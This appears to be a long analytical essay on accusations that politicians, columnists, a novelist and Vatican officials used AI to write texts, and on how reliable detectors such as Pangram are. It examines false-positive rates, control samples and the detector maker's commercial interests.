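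Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, did address the argument. The paper relies on work by Soon and others to claim that the sun could account for much of the warming. Schmidt told Jacob that this work depends on a single unusual reconstruction of past solar output, and that a recent re-examination had found that reconstruction to be "completely made up". Other scientists can check his criticism against the solar data.

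Readers can also check the paper's argument about carbon dioxide against its own numbers. Cohler and colleagues say that humans emit only about 4% of the carbon entering the air each year, and that carbon dioxide stays there for about four years, so human emissions cannot build up. But when the ocean or a plant absorbs one molecule, it usually releases another, so the short stay of each molecule does not reduce the total amount in the air. That total depends on the difference between what enters the air and what leaves it. The paper puts human emissions at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year and absorption by oceans and land at about 8 billion, and concludes that nature "rapidly" neutralises the human contribution. By those figures, about 2 billion tonnes stay in the air every year, and since nature removes more carbon than it adds, the increase must come from human emissions.

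## Parliamentary speeches: from taunt to measurement

In September 2025 the British House of Commons debated a bill on the government's plan to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative member of parliament (MP) and former minister, complained that all he could hear from the Labour side was "ChatGPT generated press releases". According to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*, his evidence was that Labour speakers kept saying "I rise to speak", which he called "an Americanism that we don't use".

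MPs have used the phrase for nearly 200 years, but they had recently begun to use it much more often. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, published shortly before the debate, searched Hansard, the official record of what members say. It found the phrase 601 times in the Commons and the Lords in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. The 2024 figure is a poor comparison because a general election closed Parliament for about six weeks that summer, but use had also more than doubled since 2023.

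ChatGPT is a plausible cause. Mike Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that the chatbot tends to open parliamentary speeches with "I rise to speak in support of", and that his team played "ChatGPT Bingo" by listening for such phrases. Another possible cause is the election, which brought in more than 300 new MPs. They learn how to speak in the Commons partly by listening to each other, so the phrase could have spread among members who had never used a chatbot.

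If ChatGPT caused the whole increase in members' use of the phrase, from 227 times in 2023 to 601 in 2025, then 374 of the 2025 uses, or 62%, came from the chatbot. Someone who accused the speaker every time would still be wrong 227 times. The 62% is also an average over all the speakers, and would be far too high for an MP who had been opening speeches that way since 2010.

*How does congressmember use AI* reports a similar count for the United States, with a clearer warning. It rejects AI detectors because of their false positives, and instead tracks words that chatbots overuse through ten years of speeches in Congress. It concedes that this can't prove that AI use increased, only that the use of those words did. TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons* is less careful. It asks whether MPs are using AI to write speeches and answers "probably yes", citing phrase data from the Pimlico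 Journal and a remark by Tugendhat. By TechRound's own account, Tugendhat was citing the same data, so his remark adds no evidence.

Tugendhat targeted Labour, but PoliticsHome's figures aren't broken down by party and include the Lords. In 2022, Luke Evans, a Conservative, gave the first AI-written speech in Parliament. Labour's Reader said that many MPs were drafting speeches with ChatGPT every day.

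Tugendhat also joked that Labour backbenchers would have to wait months or years for a reward for their "obsequiousness", since the prime minister had just reshuffled the government. His main complaint seems to have been that they were reciting praise they did not mean. The same complaint would apply to a script from party headquarters, and it has no bearing on who should govern the Chagos Islands.

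### One word in ten

A year later the Economist tried to measure what Tugendhat had guessed at. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the magazine used Pangram to check speeches, questions and comments of more than 100 words from the official records of several parliaments. About one word in ten in British debates appeared to come from AI, according to *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (Jutarnji list, 2026), a Croatian translation of the Economist's article. In Canada the share reached 20% in late 2025, the second-highest of the parliaments compared.

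Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, reports a higher share in the House of Lords than in the Commons, and puts Australia level with Canada. Smith, who covers the Canadian parliament and uses "digital asbestos" to mean AI, at first suspected that the Canadian figure was too high, because detectors make mistakes and Canadian MPs give formulaic speeches even without AI. They read out talking points from their leaders' offices, and backbenchers can get speeches on some bills from civil servants.

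The objection is reasonable, since Pangram is weaker on formulaic writing, but such writing probably explains very little of the Economist's figure. Politicians were reading out formulaic scripts long before ChatGPT. If Pangram mistook these for AI writing, it should flag many old speeches too, but it flagged none in the Welsh sample described below.

Smith was also unsurprised by the result, because people who already read out other people's words lose little by switching to a chatbot's. The public can often learn more from a flagged speech about the habits of a politician's staff than about the politician. Smith would ban all prepared speeches, whoever wrote them.

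Canadian MPs gave The Canadian Press very different accounts of their own use of AI. Luc Berthold, a Conservative, uses it for research and said he will probably use a sentence it writes if the sentence is really good. Ben Carr, a Liberal, does not use AI. He thought generating a whole speech would be "somewhat problematic" but saw nothing wrong with using AI to collect one's thoughts. Scott Reid, another Conservative, asked a chatbot during question period which rule a heckler was breaking. Only Berthold's kind of use would leave anything for a detector to find, and a detector might well miss an occasional sentence.

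The Economist also named individuals, including the Conservative MP it ranked as the heaviest user. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) quotes one MP whose speeches The Economist had flagged. He denied using AI, but said he and his assistant had "a bit of a running joke" about how his writing resembled a chatbot's. Allen calls this "wildly unconvincing".

An innocent MP whose style resembles a chatbot's would offer the same defence, however convenient it sounds. Scanning his speeches from before ChatGPT would help settle the question. This is easier with politicians than with most writers, because Hansard keeps everything they have said in the chamber. For an MP elected in 2024, someone would have to find older articles or campaign material.

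### Statements and motions in Britain and Sweden

Three weeks before the Economist's article, researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology publicised their own count. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* covers 4,209 written statements from the British parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one, from 2021 to April 2026. The researchers avoided speeches because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk, which chatbots imitate badly, so realistic AI training examples would have been hard to produce. Written statements at Westminster come mostly from ministers, so civil servants presumably draft many of them.

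The team built its own detector. For each country it took 1,400 texts written between 2014 and 2020, had a chatbot summarise each one, and then had a chatbot write a new text from the summary, as a busy politician might do with a list of points. From these pairs the detector learned a weight for each common word and each common pair of neighbouring words. The weight is positive if the word or pair is typical of the AI versions and negative if it is typical of the human ones. To judge a new text, the detector adds up the weights:

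s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here f is how often a word or word pair occurs, w is its weight, and α is a constant. A text counts as AI-generated if its score s is zero or more, and the result is more reliable the further s is from zero. Unlike with Pangram, an accused author could see exactly which words raised the score, which the researchers consider essential for avoiding false accusations. They also stress that a score usually depends on many words together, so no single phrase shows that an author used AI.

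They ran the detector on whole texts, then on each paragraph separately. The table compares the earliest period, before ChatGPT's release, with the latest.

| Texts flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, whole text | 0.13% | 2.1% |
| Britain, at least one paragraph | 2.35% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, whole text | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

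Every flag in the "before" column is almost certainly false. The paragraph method produces more of them because a British statement has about 12 paragraphs on average, and each one is another chance for an error. In an initial test, the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written British paragraphs. At that rate, if errors are independent, a statement with ten paragraphs has a 47% chance of at least one false flag. The researchers therefore ignored paragraphs with scores close to zero, which reduced the rate for British statements to 2.35%. Their tests show that a stricter cut-off would have reduced it almost to zero while still classifying about 90% of the statements, but they did not use it for their main figures.

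Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) opens with the finding that 243 of about 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted content. At the 2021 rate of false flags, the detector would have flagged nearly 100 of the 4,200 even if people had written them all, so around two in five of the 243 flags may be false. The university's list of yearly percentages for texts "with some AI content" begins with 3.5% for 2022, although ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year.

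The increase itself is much better supported. If the detector wrongly flagged statements at the same rate in 2026 as in 2021, about 13% of British statements in 2026 contained some AI text, or more if the detector missed any. The researchers also searched all the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "language model", and found none in which the author disclosed using AI.

Some press coverage exaggerated the result. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported that researchers had found AI-written text in up to 15% of "parliamentary speeches". The study included no speeches, and the 15% is the share of British statements with at least one flagged paragraph. The detector classified only 2.1% of that year's statements as AI-generated when it analysed each one as a whole.

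### The Senedd sample

Joe Allen, who writes a newsletter on Welsh politics, ran a smaller test with a better control group. He took 600 contributions to debates in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. He matched each later contribution with an earlier one of similar length and from the same type of business, so a minister's prepared answer was compared with another prepared answer. Then he ran them all through Pangram.

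Pangram flagged none of the earlier contributions. It rated 43 of the later ones, or 14.3%, as fully or partly AI-generated. The share rose over the three later periods, from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the Welsh election that year. Allen found flagged speeches from all the major parties and from government ministers.

Pangram flagged none of the 300 earlier contributions, all written by humans, so by the 3/n rule its false positive rate on Senedd speeches is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. (At exactly 1%, the chance of no flags would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.) At least 257 of the later contributions passed as human. At a 1% false positive rate, about 260 human speeches would produce two or three false flags, so perhaps 3 of the 43 flags are mistakes, though with bad luck there could be five or six.

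That is the pessimistic end of the range. Pangram's error rate in larger tests is far lower, even when "partly AI" counts as a flag, and at those rates we would expect fewer than one false flag in Allen's sample. Removing three flags would lower the share from 14.3% to 13.3%, too little to matter. AI text that Pangram missed could easily raise the share by more than that one percentage point.

The same three errors matter a great deal to the speakers flagged. A newspaper that printed all 43 names might falsely accuse three people, and the results would not show which three. Allen wrote that "this isn't really a name and shame exercise" and did not list the speakers, though he named two members whose online posts Pangram often flags.

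The trend needs a little more caution. The three percentages are consistent with 1, 15 and 27 flags in groups of 100 contributions each. The single flag from 2024–25 could be an error, so it is not firm evidence of AI use. The jump to 15 is far too big to be chance. The later rise from 15 to 27 is less certain. Two samples of 100 can differ by that much by chance about one time in 28, and the election had also changed who was speaking.

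Allen could test only contributions in English, because Pangram does not support Welsh. He also warns that he did not choose the sample to represent all Senedd debate, so the result does not show that AI wrote 14.3% of what members said there. The "fully or partly" category also includes both speeches that a chatbot wrote and speeches that it edited.

Members had noticed the change themselves. In June 2025 Elin Jones, then the Senedd's presiding officer, told the chamber she had begun a private game of working out which speeches AI had written, and thought she might have heard one in the previous two or three weeks. Allen suggests that each member publish, alongside the register of interests, a statement of how their office uses AI, such as for research only, for editing or for everything. Members could lie, but a statement would at least indicate how they use AI, which a Pangram score does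 not. A member who had declared using AI for editing would also have less to fear from a flag.

### A label and a photograph

Sometimes AI use can be spotted without statistics. In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative in the legislature of New Brunswick, Canada, was arguing against the creation of advocacy offices when he read out, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", and carried on. Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, quotes the line in full. It is a leftover trace in spoken form, and it is stronger evidence of AI use than "I rise to speak", which MPs have said for generations, because speakers don't normally comment on how naturally a speech flows while delivering it.

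The rest of the line describes the new version as reading like a legislative speech instead of "a series of short points". So the chatbot wrote that section's sentences, but the points may have come from Oliver, his staff or an earlier answer by the chatbot.

A month earlier, the summary of an amendment by Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, had appeared with a chatbot label still in it. Critics claimed that her team had used AI to work on draft legislation. Luna's side replied that it had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, only to check spelling and grammar (Cooper, 2026). Engadget, a technology site, ran the story under the dismissive headline *C'mon, You Don't Need An AI To Check Your Spelling*.

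The label proves that some of the summary passed through a chatbot. It is no evidence that AI drafted the legislation, because a summary tells other members what an amendment would do and is separate from the text they vote on. The label is also consistent with the proofreading explanation. When someone pastes in a finished paragraph and asks for corrections, a chatbot often returns the whole paragraph with a label or an introductory line, so the same label can appear whether the chatbot corrected the paragraph or wrote it.

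Engadget's headline is fair as mockery, since ordinary word processors check spelling. But many people use chatbots for this, including scientists with far more writing practice than most congressional staff. Luna's office could support its account by publishing the draft it gave to Claude. If the draft and the published summary differ only in commas and spelling, the charge that AI wrote the summary is false, despite the label.

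The British case began on 13 November 2026, when a train passenger took pictures that appeared to show an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham consulting ChatGPT before Burnham spoke to the Welsh Labour party. The Mail on Sunday, which is generally hostile to Labour, published the pictures and said that the aide had wanted ideas for making the speech more emotive. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, the prime minister's office replied that the aide had asked for comments on an existing draft and that none of ChatGPT's suggestions were in the speech Burnham gave.

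The newspaper's version is mainly a charge of insincerity. Aides ordinarily ask colleagues how to make a speech more moving, but asking a chatbot looks worse because it suggests that nobody felt the emotion. Berthold made a similar point about his own speeches in Canada, saying that Quebecers have a lot of emotion "and AI doesn't have any".

If the government's account is accurate, though, ChatGPT contributed no words to the speech, which could at most be called AI-checked. If any of the suggestions are legible in the photographs, readers can check that account by looking for them in the speech as Burnham delivered it. A match would show that the denial was false. Finding none would be weaker evidence in the government's favour, since the aide may have received other suggestions that the passenger didn't photograph.

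The office also said that "The PM writes most of his own speeches", but did not say who wrote this one. That reply addresses a broader charge than the photographs support, and it leaves open the most likely possibility, that a human speechwriter wrote the draft.

Even Burnham's defenders described the episode imprecisely. In *The Slop Gap*, an article for the Labour-aligned newsletter ThinkLabour, Davey (2026) accuses the press of a double standard because news sites running such stories also offer AI-generated summaries of them. The complaint is reasonable, although readers can see that the summaries come from AI. But Davey writes that the adviser was using ChatGPT "to edit a speech", which is more than Downing Street had admitted. She next cites the Economist's finding that AI generates one in ten words spoken in Parliament, though by the government's account this speech contained no AI-generated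 words.

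## Public detector verdicts on a columnist, a novelist and a pope

On 24 August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak", in which Stanley Druckenmiller attacked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for buying long-term government bonds to lower their yields. Druckenmiller had worked with Bessent under George Soros, and people sometimes call him Bessent's mentor. Readers ran the column through Pangram, and the economist Claudia Sahm posted a result of 100% AI. The next day Druckenmiller told a reporter "of course I used AI", according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said he now used it for all his writing, much as he used a calculator for maths.

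He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. The score is consistent with his account, because someone who argued with a chatbot for a day and someone who accepted its first draft could both get 100%.

### Bonds or authorship

Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* reports that the financial world paid more attention to the column's criticism of Bessent than to its style. Sahm turned the AI use into a joke at Bessent's expense, writing that Druckenmiller "Didn't even waste his time writing up why Bessent was wrong." Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, describes critics who focused on authorship instead. They called the column "Claudeslop", doubted that Druckenmiller had written any of it, and asked whether the editors should have stopped it.

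Neither account mentions Bessent or an ally using the charge, nor do the reports by NOTUS and Semafor. Someone on Bessent's side may have used it, but the accusation spread without visible help from them.

It would have been a weak reply anyway. Druckenmiller's column called the purchases "price management" rather than "liquidity management", meaning the Treasury was buying to push yields down, not just to keep bonds easy to trade. Readers can check that claim against what the Treasury bought and when, regardless of who wrote it.

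*Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reproduces part of a longer defence that Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, gave two days after the admission. Gigot forbids his own staff to let AI draft a column, but he judges outside contributors by the argument they stand behind. He asks how AI differs from the speechwriters politicians and chief executives already employ, and he suspects Druckenmiller had human help with his earlier pieces.

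Gigot's comparison is a good answer to the authorship charge. AI detectors don't look for human ghostwriters, so they may expose a contributor who uses a chatbot but will normally pass one who can afford a ghostwriter, although neither wrote the prose. The comparison is less helpful on whether the author thought hard about the piece, which a detector score can't determine. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, raised that concern with NOTUS.

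### Guest columns and local news

Semafor scanned 310 guest columns from the Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post for the month up to 26 August. Pangram rated 10 at least 80% AI and another 40 partly AI. At Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, all ten ratings are probably correct. Even at 1 in 630, the rate for any AI label in an older version, the expected number of mistakes among the 50 is below one. What the 40 authors did is less certain, since "partly AI" can mean drafting or editing.

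Of the 50 columns, 12 appeared in the Times, 17 in the Post and 21 in the Journal. The Times bans AI in drafting guest essays, and the Post makes guest writers confirm they did not use it to create or manipulate their text. Neither newspaper commented on the results. One of the Post's columns, by Santiago Schnell, then provost of Dartmouth, was about AI cheating at universities. Pangram rated it 100% AI. Schnell said he had written it from his own thinking and then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar.

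Semafor also named Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, because Pangram had flagged her essay in the Times. She did not respond. The only evidence Semafor offered was the flag and a sample of the flagged text.

A much larger count comes from the University of Maryland study whose labels changed when a Journal editor rescanned three articles. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. AI use was more common at smaller local outlets, at newspapers owned by certain groups, and in articles on subjects such as weather and technology. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found only five that disclosed any AI use.

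They also scanned 45,000 opinion pieces from the three national newspapers that Semafor later studied, and found them 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as the papers' news articles. That fits Gigot's distinction between staff and contributors, since many opinion pieces come from people whose main job is not writing.

Pangram's founders, Spero and Emi, are among the study's eight authors and have an obvious interest in its finding that AI text is common and that newspapers seldom disclose it. But false positives are a poor explanation for the 9%, because at 1 false label in 630, fewer than 300 of the nearly 17,000 flagged articles would be human-written. The comparison between opinion and news is even more reliable, because a general tendency to flag too much would affect both.

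The AI-generated articles were also 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims. Some of that gap may be due to differences between newspapers, since one with few editors might both use more AI and miss more errors.

### The withdrawn novels

Jerry Falade's first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, drew 14 bidders at auction. Minotaur, an American crime imprint of Macmillan, offered a reported $2 million to $2.5 million for it and a second book. Then people who had read the manuscript began saying it looked like AI, and within days his agents at Europa Content withdrew it. Falade, a doctoral student, denies using AI and says he is "completely innocent".

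Unlike Druckenmiller's accusers, the agents produced no detector result, and by 7 August the agency had published no drafts or version history. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) collects the evidence reported in the book trade press. Three of the four items are complaints about style: sentences of the form "this, not that", odd metaphors and flat prose. The fourth is a meeting on 29 July that led to the withdrawal, at which parts of Falade's account reportedly changed.

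The complaints about style are very weak evidence of AI use, since many published novelists write that way. The changed account could be stronger evidence, depending on what changed. A writer who first denied all AI use and then admitted to having AI check his grammar would have contradicted himself, but checking grammar is very different from having a chatbot write the novel. Falade says "no one asked me anything", which is hard to reconcile with the reported meeting unless he means that nobody asked before the rumours spread.

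Sandy Hodgman, who handled foreign rights, said they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", which is not a claim that AI wrote it. An agent who can't vouch for a manuscript may reasonably stop selling it, even if the author is innocent. But outsiders will take the withdrawal as a verdict against Falade.

Illingworth recommends writing in software that keeps a version history. Friedman's objection that a chatbot can work from genuine notes also applies here, but a version history is harder to fake than a folder of drafts because the software sets the timestamps as the writer works. Someone could still retype a chatbot's text over several months.

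Falade, who is Black, has pointed out that three Black authors landed major deals in 2026 and that AI suspicions cancelled or disrupted all three. Three cases justify asking whether publishers apply the charge unevenly, but answering that would require counting other authors' major deals and how many of those drew suspicion. In Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman's experiments, readers did not suspect Black freelancers significantly more than white ones, but they were judging press releases rather than books with seven-figure contracts.

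Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* is sometimes grouped with Falade's book, although the evidence is different. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the novel's American release and withdrew the British edition after a long investigation, prompted by evidence from the New York Times. Ballard accepts that AI was involved but, as Illingworth reports, she blames an acquaintance whom she had paid to work on the book when it was still self-published, and says she didn't know that this person was using AI. She is pursuing legal action.

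### Why some of the accused lost more than others

Dhawan sees a double standard, in which a billionaire can use AI openly while an accusation of using it ruins a novelist. Money did matter, because Druckenmiller would have lost only one article if the Journal had withdrawn his column, while Falade depended on agents and a publisher who could end the deal on suspicion alone. Druckenmiller also had a long public record, so Gigot could say that nobody doubted the opinions were his. A first-time novelist has no earlier novels to compare with the new one.

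A writer's standing does not explain every case. Earlier that August, the Financial Times attached its disclaimer to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, who had used AI to condense a longer draft. That sounds like lighter use than Druckenmiller's. His standing did not protect him, because the newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process, while the Journal has no such rule for contributors. Hank Green, a popular science YouTuber, faced a backlash from his fans over AI in his scripts.

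H.M. Wolfe, a science fiction romance writer, is a closer comparison for Falade. She had a self-published bestseller and a seven-figure deal with Simon & Schuster when readers accused her of using AI and cited Pangram results. Dhawan attributes her survival to firm denials, devoted fans and general scepticism about detectors. The public evidence against her was at least as specific as that against Falade, but her book had already sold, so her publisher could see that readers wanted it.

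A true charge of using AI is more serious for a novelist than for a columnist like Druckenmiller, because people buy a novel largely for the writing. People read Druckenmiller for his judgement about bonds, which they can get even if a chatbot wrote the sentences. This difference does not justify accepting weaker evidence against novelists, but Falade lost his deal even though there was less public evidence against him than against Druckenmiller.

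### The pope's letter on AI

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published the roughly 42,000-word *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching). It warned of the dangers of AI, and the pope called for the technology to be "disarmed". The next day the AI researcher Linch Zhang accused Vatican officials of using AI to write parts of it. In *Claude, Author of the Humanitas*, Zhang was excited by the encyclical and suspected that the pope had not known about the use of AI, so this was not an opponent's attack.

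The letter is too long for Pangram to scan at once, so each person who tested it chose a part. Two of the results in the table come from the technology site The Verge and are reposted in Belshaw's *Did the Pope use AI to write about the dangers of AI?* The rest are Linch's.

| Text | Share flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|
| Encyclical, first 20 paragraphs | 11% |
| Encyclical, about 2,000 words chosen by The Verge | 46% |
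| Encyclical, first chapter | 62% |
| Four earlier encyclicals, first 20 paragraphs of each | 0% |
| Leo's speech presenting the encyclical | 0% |
| Part of an earlier encyclical, translated from Italian by three chatbots | 0% |

The first three figures can all be correct because none of them measures the whole letter, and some sections scored close to zero while others scored very high. Linch took this to mean that a few officials had used AI heavily and most had not. Others repeated the finding less carefully. SPZh's *Papal encyclical text was written with AI, study says* said that a bot had created the seventh and eighth paragraphs entirely.

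The results for earlier encyclicals suggest that papal prose alone does not lead Pangram to flag a text as AI-written. *No, Magnifica Humanitas is not AI-written*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that Pangram probably trained on those texts and so learned to classify them as human. The result for Leo's speech is less open to this objection because the speech was new, but it belongs to a different genre from an encyclical. Unpublished Vatican drafts from before ChatGPT would be a better control, since Pangram could not have trained on them.

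Linch's evidence from style is weaker. The letter contains 127 em-dashes, compared with none in the previous encyclical, by Pope Francis. Source Library's *Did an AI Write the Pope's AI Encyclical?* (2026) extended the comparison to eight encyclicals and counted both long and short dashes. *Magnifica Humanitas* has 3.14 dashes per thousand words, but Benedict XVI's *Spe Salvi*, from 2007, has 8.03. Leo also uses many dashes in his speeches, while Francis avoided them.

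Source Library, a digital library that uses AI to read historical texts, also ran its own detector. It was a small version of Binoculars, which compares how predictable a passage is to two language models. Lower scores are more typical of AI. Paragraphs that Claude wrote in the style of an encyclical averaged 0.947, *Magnifica Humanitas* averaged 0.975, and Francis's last encyclical averaged 0.979. Source Library concluded that *Magnifica Humanitas* belonged with the human texts.

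That average can't rule out what Linch actually proposed. Suppose Claude had written 11% of the paragraphs and people had written the rest in a style that scored like Francis's. The expected average would be

0.11 × 0.947 + 0.89 × 0.979 = 0.9755

which is almost exactly what Source Library measured. The match is no evidence for AI use either, because a gap of 0.004 between two encyclicals could easily come from subject or style. The test is just too weak to detect a small share of AI text. Source Library acknowledges that its detector separates Claude from human writing only weakly, and that it can't rule out AI assistance.

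Pangram rated a passage on the Tower of Babel as the part of the letter most likely to be AI-written, while Source Library's detector rated the Babel imagery among the most human parts.

### Translation and the Vatican's silence

Pangram might have flagged the English encyclical only because a translator used AI. Linch tested this by scanning the Italian version, and Pangram flagged even more of it. But Italian may not have been the original language. In National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026), a Vatican official says there was "no original" version, which the article attributes to the many nationalities of the people who contribute to such documents. If a section was drafted in English or Spanish, the Italian would be a translation too.

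The last row of the table is better evidence against the translation theory, although it rests on a single excerpt. A translator who also asked a chatbot to improve the style would be doing AI editing, which Pangram does tend to flag. The Latin text won't settle the matter because, according to a comment under *Claude, Author of the Humanitas* on LessWrong, the Vatican now finishes the Latin last, as a translation of the Italian.

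The LessWrong reply also argues that several people wrote and reviewed the letter together, so nobody could have used ChatGPT in secret. In *Infighting in the Roman Curia?*, Lawler agrees that experts regularly draft papal documents, but sees abundant evidence that this draft did not circulate among the Vatican's offices before publication. If fewer people reviewed it, they could more easily have missed one contributor's use of AI.

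The best-known denial came from Christopher Hale, who wrote that the accusation was "100% false" and that the first drafts were "written on paper with a pen". His post drew about 33,000 likes, and some people called him an editor of the encyclical. PBS's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers* identifies him as the writer of a newsletter about the pope. One of the accusers replied that Hale used AI in his own work, a charge that at most affects his credibility. Asking how he knew would have been more useful. The Atlantic and the fact-checking site Snopes reportedly asked him for evidence and had received none when Linch wrote about the subject again. Even a handwritten first draft would not rule out the use of AI in a later one.

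The Vatican had not answered questions about the findings when AIChief's *Pope's AI Warning* appeared. In July, The Next Web's *To prove the anti-AI Pope's words were human, his camp used AI* reported that the Vatican had never confirmed the claim and that nobody had proved it. The same article describes a certificate of human authorship for *Maps of Hope*, a collection of Leo's speeches and writings. The certificate does not cover the encyclical, although the headline of Loupia's *Le Vatican utilise un détecteur d'IA* (2026) states that it does.

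Pangram's results make it likely that AI wrote or edited some of the letter's wording. They don't support Linch's conclusion that AI wrote it "in large part". The Vatican could clear up much of the dispute by releasing drafts of the flagged paragraphs, or by saying how its writers and translators use AI.

Even if Linch is right about the drafting, the charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks, because the encyclical does not condemn all use of AI. It says technology can "heal, connect, educate", and Tirto's *Pope Leo XIV's Writings Verified by Proudly Human* quotes the encyclical's advice that people should learn when and for what purpose not to use AI. An official who had a chatbot draft moral teaching may have failed to follow that advice, but that would not make the advice wrong.

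### What the detector company gains

Every posted score advertises Pangram. When Druckenmiller confessed, he publicly confirmed that the company's software worked. A denial hurts its reputation much less than a confession helps it, because accused writers can seldom prove that they wrote unaided. The public therefore sees a growing number of confirmed hits, while any mistakes mostly remain disputed. This makes Pangram seem more accurate than its famous accusations can show.

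Accusations also create customers for AI detectors, because a publisher that has seen Hachette withdraw a novel has a reason to scan manuscripts before buying them, and a writer who fears exposure has a reason to scan their own. In July 2026, the same month Substack gave readers a button for scanning posts, the investment firm Menlo Ventures raised $9 million for Pangram, according to CJR. Pangram also has deals with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and PubShield, which scans manuscripts. A journalist who writes about AI had repeatedly urged Substack to work with Pangram, and introduced a Substack co-founder to Spero.

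CJR's profile of Spero cites a finding that more than 9% of American newspaper articles contained AI text, and attributes it to University of Maryland researchers who used Pangram. The profile does not mention that Spero co-wrote the study, so a reader would reasonably take the number as independent support for his business.

Pangram profits from its results, but dismissing them for that reason would repeat the accusers' mistake of judging a claim by its source. Independent tests of Pangram's false positive rate mostly agree with the company's claims. Pangram also has a commercial reason to avoid false accusations, since a low error rate is its main selling point. It has less reason to discourage people from reading too much into correct flags, because a screenshot of "100% AI" attracts more attention than an explanation that the author may have supplied the argument and rejected half of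 the chatbot's suggestions.

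## "Defense by ChatGPT": US prosecutors and the Bhengura case

In autumn 2026 federal prosecutors in Texas filed Pangram results in court to attack the work of a defendant's lawyers. The defendant, Khalwinder Singh Bhengura, is an Indian immigrant, about 70 years old, who worked a night shift preparing airline meals. Nissenbaum (2026), in *An Indian grandfather who cast a ballot in Texas*, reports that he became a permanent resident in 2022. According to the indictment, he registered to vote in 2024 and voted in that year's presidential election, which only citizens may do.

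Federal authorities arrested Bhengura on 10 September 2026, during a Trump administration campaign against voting by noncitizens. Five days later they announced charges against seven people in the district. Prosecutor Ryan Raybould said investigators had ruled out a misunderstanding or paperwork error, according to *Federal charges announced in Texas are part of broader Trump focus* (Wilder, 2026).

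Bhengura's lawyers say the case arose from a misunderstanding, according to *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026). They say he wrongly stated on a driving licence application that he was a citizen, but that he doesn't speak English well and did not know he was committing a crime. In October a jury found him guilty on two of three counts. WBAP's *Tarrant County Conviction Puts Focus On Illegal Voting As Early Voting Proceeds* (2026) reported the conviction on 29 October, so no more than seven weeks passed between his arrest and the verdict.

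### A rule that allows AI

The Northern District of Texas' *Criminal Rules* (2024) let lawyers use generative AI, but a brief (a document setting out a party's legal arguments) must carry a notice on its first page if it was prepared with generative AI. A party that files a brief without the notice certifies that AI prepared no part of it. The judge may order the party to identify the parts that AI prepared. The judges adopted the rule in June 2024, in *Special Order No. 2-98*, and it took effect that September, though Koebler calls it recent.

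The rule defines the kind of tool but does not distinguish text that AI wrote from text it edited or checked, and "prepared using" could cover anything the tool did. The rule also applies only to briefs, so the self-represented man described in Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) could not have broken it, even if AI had helped him write the complaint setting out his claims.

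Few American courts forbid AI. A tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray lists 190 court orders that require disclosure or verification, 479 that urge caution and five that prohibit AI. The Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* requires lawyers before Judge Brantley Starr to promise either that AI will draft nothing or that a human will check what it drafts against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025) requires lawyers to name the tool and certify their own review under penalty of perjury.

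Requiring verification is more useful than requiring a bare notice that AI was used, because the courts' main worry is false content and a notice doesn't show whether anyone checked for it. The neighbouring Eastern District of Texas amended its rule after seeing more filings with unverified AI-generated content, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment*.

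### The prosecutors' filing

Some of the defence's filings disclosed that "portions of this brief were prepared with the assistance of" a generative AI tool. The prosecutors ran several of the filings through Pangram and attached the results as exhibits. "This case has turned into defense by ChatGPT," they wrote, comparing their task to answering "a robot that is attempting to practice law". They called the motions frivolous, meritless and "AI slop".

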